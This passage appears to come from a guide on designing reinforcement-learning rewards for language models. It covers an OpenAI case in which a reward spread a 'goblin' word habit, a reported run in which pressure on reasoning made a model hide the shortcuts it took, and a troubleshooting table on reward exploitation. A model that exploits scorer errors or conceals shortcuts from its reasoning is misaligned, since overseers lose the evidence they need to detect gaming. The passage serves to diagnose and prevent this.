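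Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that they were concentrated in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which was instructed to be playful and to undercut pretension. This personality produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. If a general internet trend were the cause, the word would have appeared more evenly across responses.

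OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Nobody had intended to reward metaphors about creatures, but they were evidently one way of sounding playful.

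This did not explain why goblins also appeared without the personality. The company tracked the word during training with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. Suppose 1 in 100 Nerdy responses mentions a goblin and 1 in 8,000 others does. If both rates triple, the habit still seems specific to the Nerdy personality, yet a third of all mentions come from users who never chose it. The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, so the parallel rise suggests that the habit transferred, but this comparison isn't a controlled experiment with the reward removed.

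Reusing the model's outputs as training data then strengthened the habit. Reinforcement learning made goblins more common in the outputs, and some of these outputs became examples for supervised fine-tuning. A model trained to imitate them was more likely to mention goblins from the start. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Further investigation found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

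The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures less once the personality was gone. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. For Codex, the company added an instruction to the model's prompt against mentioning the creatures, which suppresses the habit without removing it from the model.

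For a designer, this means running the word-frequency test on prompts where the reward doesn't apply as well as on those where it does. Once a word stands out, the audit's comparison can trace it to a component. For each prompt with samples of both kinds, subtract the average score of the samples without the word from the average score of those with it:

$$u(w) = \operatorname{mean}_{x}\big(\bar r_{\text{with } w}(x) - \bar r_{\text{without } w}(x)\big)$$

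If the log recorded each component separately, a positive value for one component and values near zero for the rest point to the source. Samples with the word may also be better in other ways, so the designers should replace the word in a few samples and score them again. If the score drops, the scorer rewards the word itself. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

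### Training pressure on the reasoning

Developers read a model's written reasoning to learn how it reached an answer, but training can make that text less informative. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage on this from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The passage describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the written reasoning.

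During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features of the solutions that usually accompany shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features track the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning made these mentions rarer.

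If a penalty for shortcuts depends on both the solution and the reasoning that reveals the shortcut, the policy can avoid the penalty by changing only the reasoning. The designers may then lose the evidence they would use to detect gaming, just as they would lose a held-out measure by adding it to the reward. The penalty should therefore depend on the solution alone, which means the program has to remove the reasoning before it passes a sample to the scorer. The designers can test this by altering the reasoning in a few samples and confirming that the scores stay the same.

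### A test with real users

The final check is to have the intended readers use the text for its purpose. For the leaflets, patients could read one version and then decide whether to take a tablet on the morning of an operation. For image captions, blind shoppers could use them to choose between two coats. Asking people which text they prefer is not a substitute, because they may prefer a confident, well-formatted text that leads them to take the wrong dose.

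Each participant should see one version at random: the starting model's text, the trained policy's text, or the text the starting model writes when the prompt asks for the desired quality. The last version matters because a good prompt sometimes achieves as much as training. The main result is the share of people who complete the task correctly. The study should also report time and text length, since Laban and colleagues' readers finished sooner partly because the texts were shorter. An 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 80% requires about 290 people per version, so this test suits the end of a project better than every checkpoint.

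The tasks also need to be new. A team that picks the best of thirty checkpoints by a held-out measure is selecting partly for luck. If all thirty were equally good and their errors independent, the chosen one would still appear about two standard errors better than average.

When a check fails, the symptom usually narrows down the cause:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|
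| Total reward rises while one component falls | The other component varies more within groups | Standardise the components separately, or set a minimum for the one that falls |
| Reward rises while held-out quality falls | The policy exploits errors in the scorer | Return to the best checkpoint and correct the scorer |
| Reward stays flat from the start | All samples for a prompt score the same | Lower the threshold or give partial credit |
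| One word or phrase spreads | A scorer favours it | Rescore samples without it, then retrain or replace the scorer |
| Full stops in the middle of sentences | A readability formula counts sentence length | Add a fluency score with enough weight |
| Long passages copied from the source | The reward keeps rising with similarity or support | Cap the similarity reward, or give credit only for the policy's own sentences |
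| Outputs keep growing | Each extra detail may earn something and costs nothing | Penalise false and irrelevant statements, and limit length |
| Outputs shrink or become refusals | The reward punishes errors but not omissions | Add a reward for coverage |
| A habit appears on prompts without the reward | Training transferred it, or reused outputs contain it | Correct the reward and filter the data before the next model starts training |
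| The reasoning stops mentioning shortcuts that the solutions still contain | The reward depends partly on the reasoning | Hide the reasoning from the scorer |
| All automatic scores improve but users do no better | The held-out measures resemble the reward | Build a new measure from the users' task |
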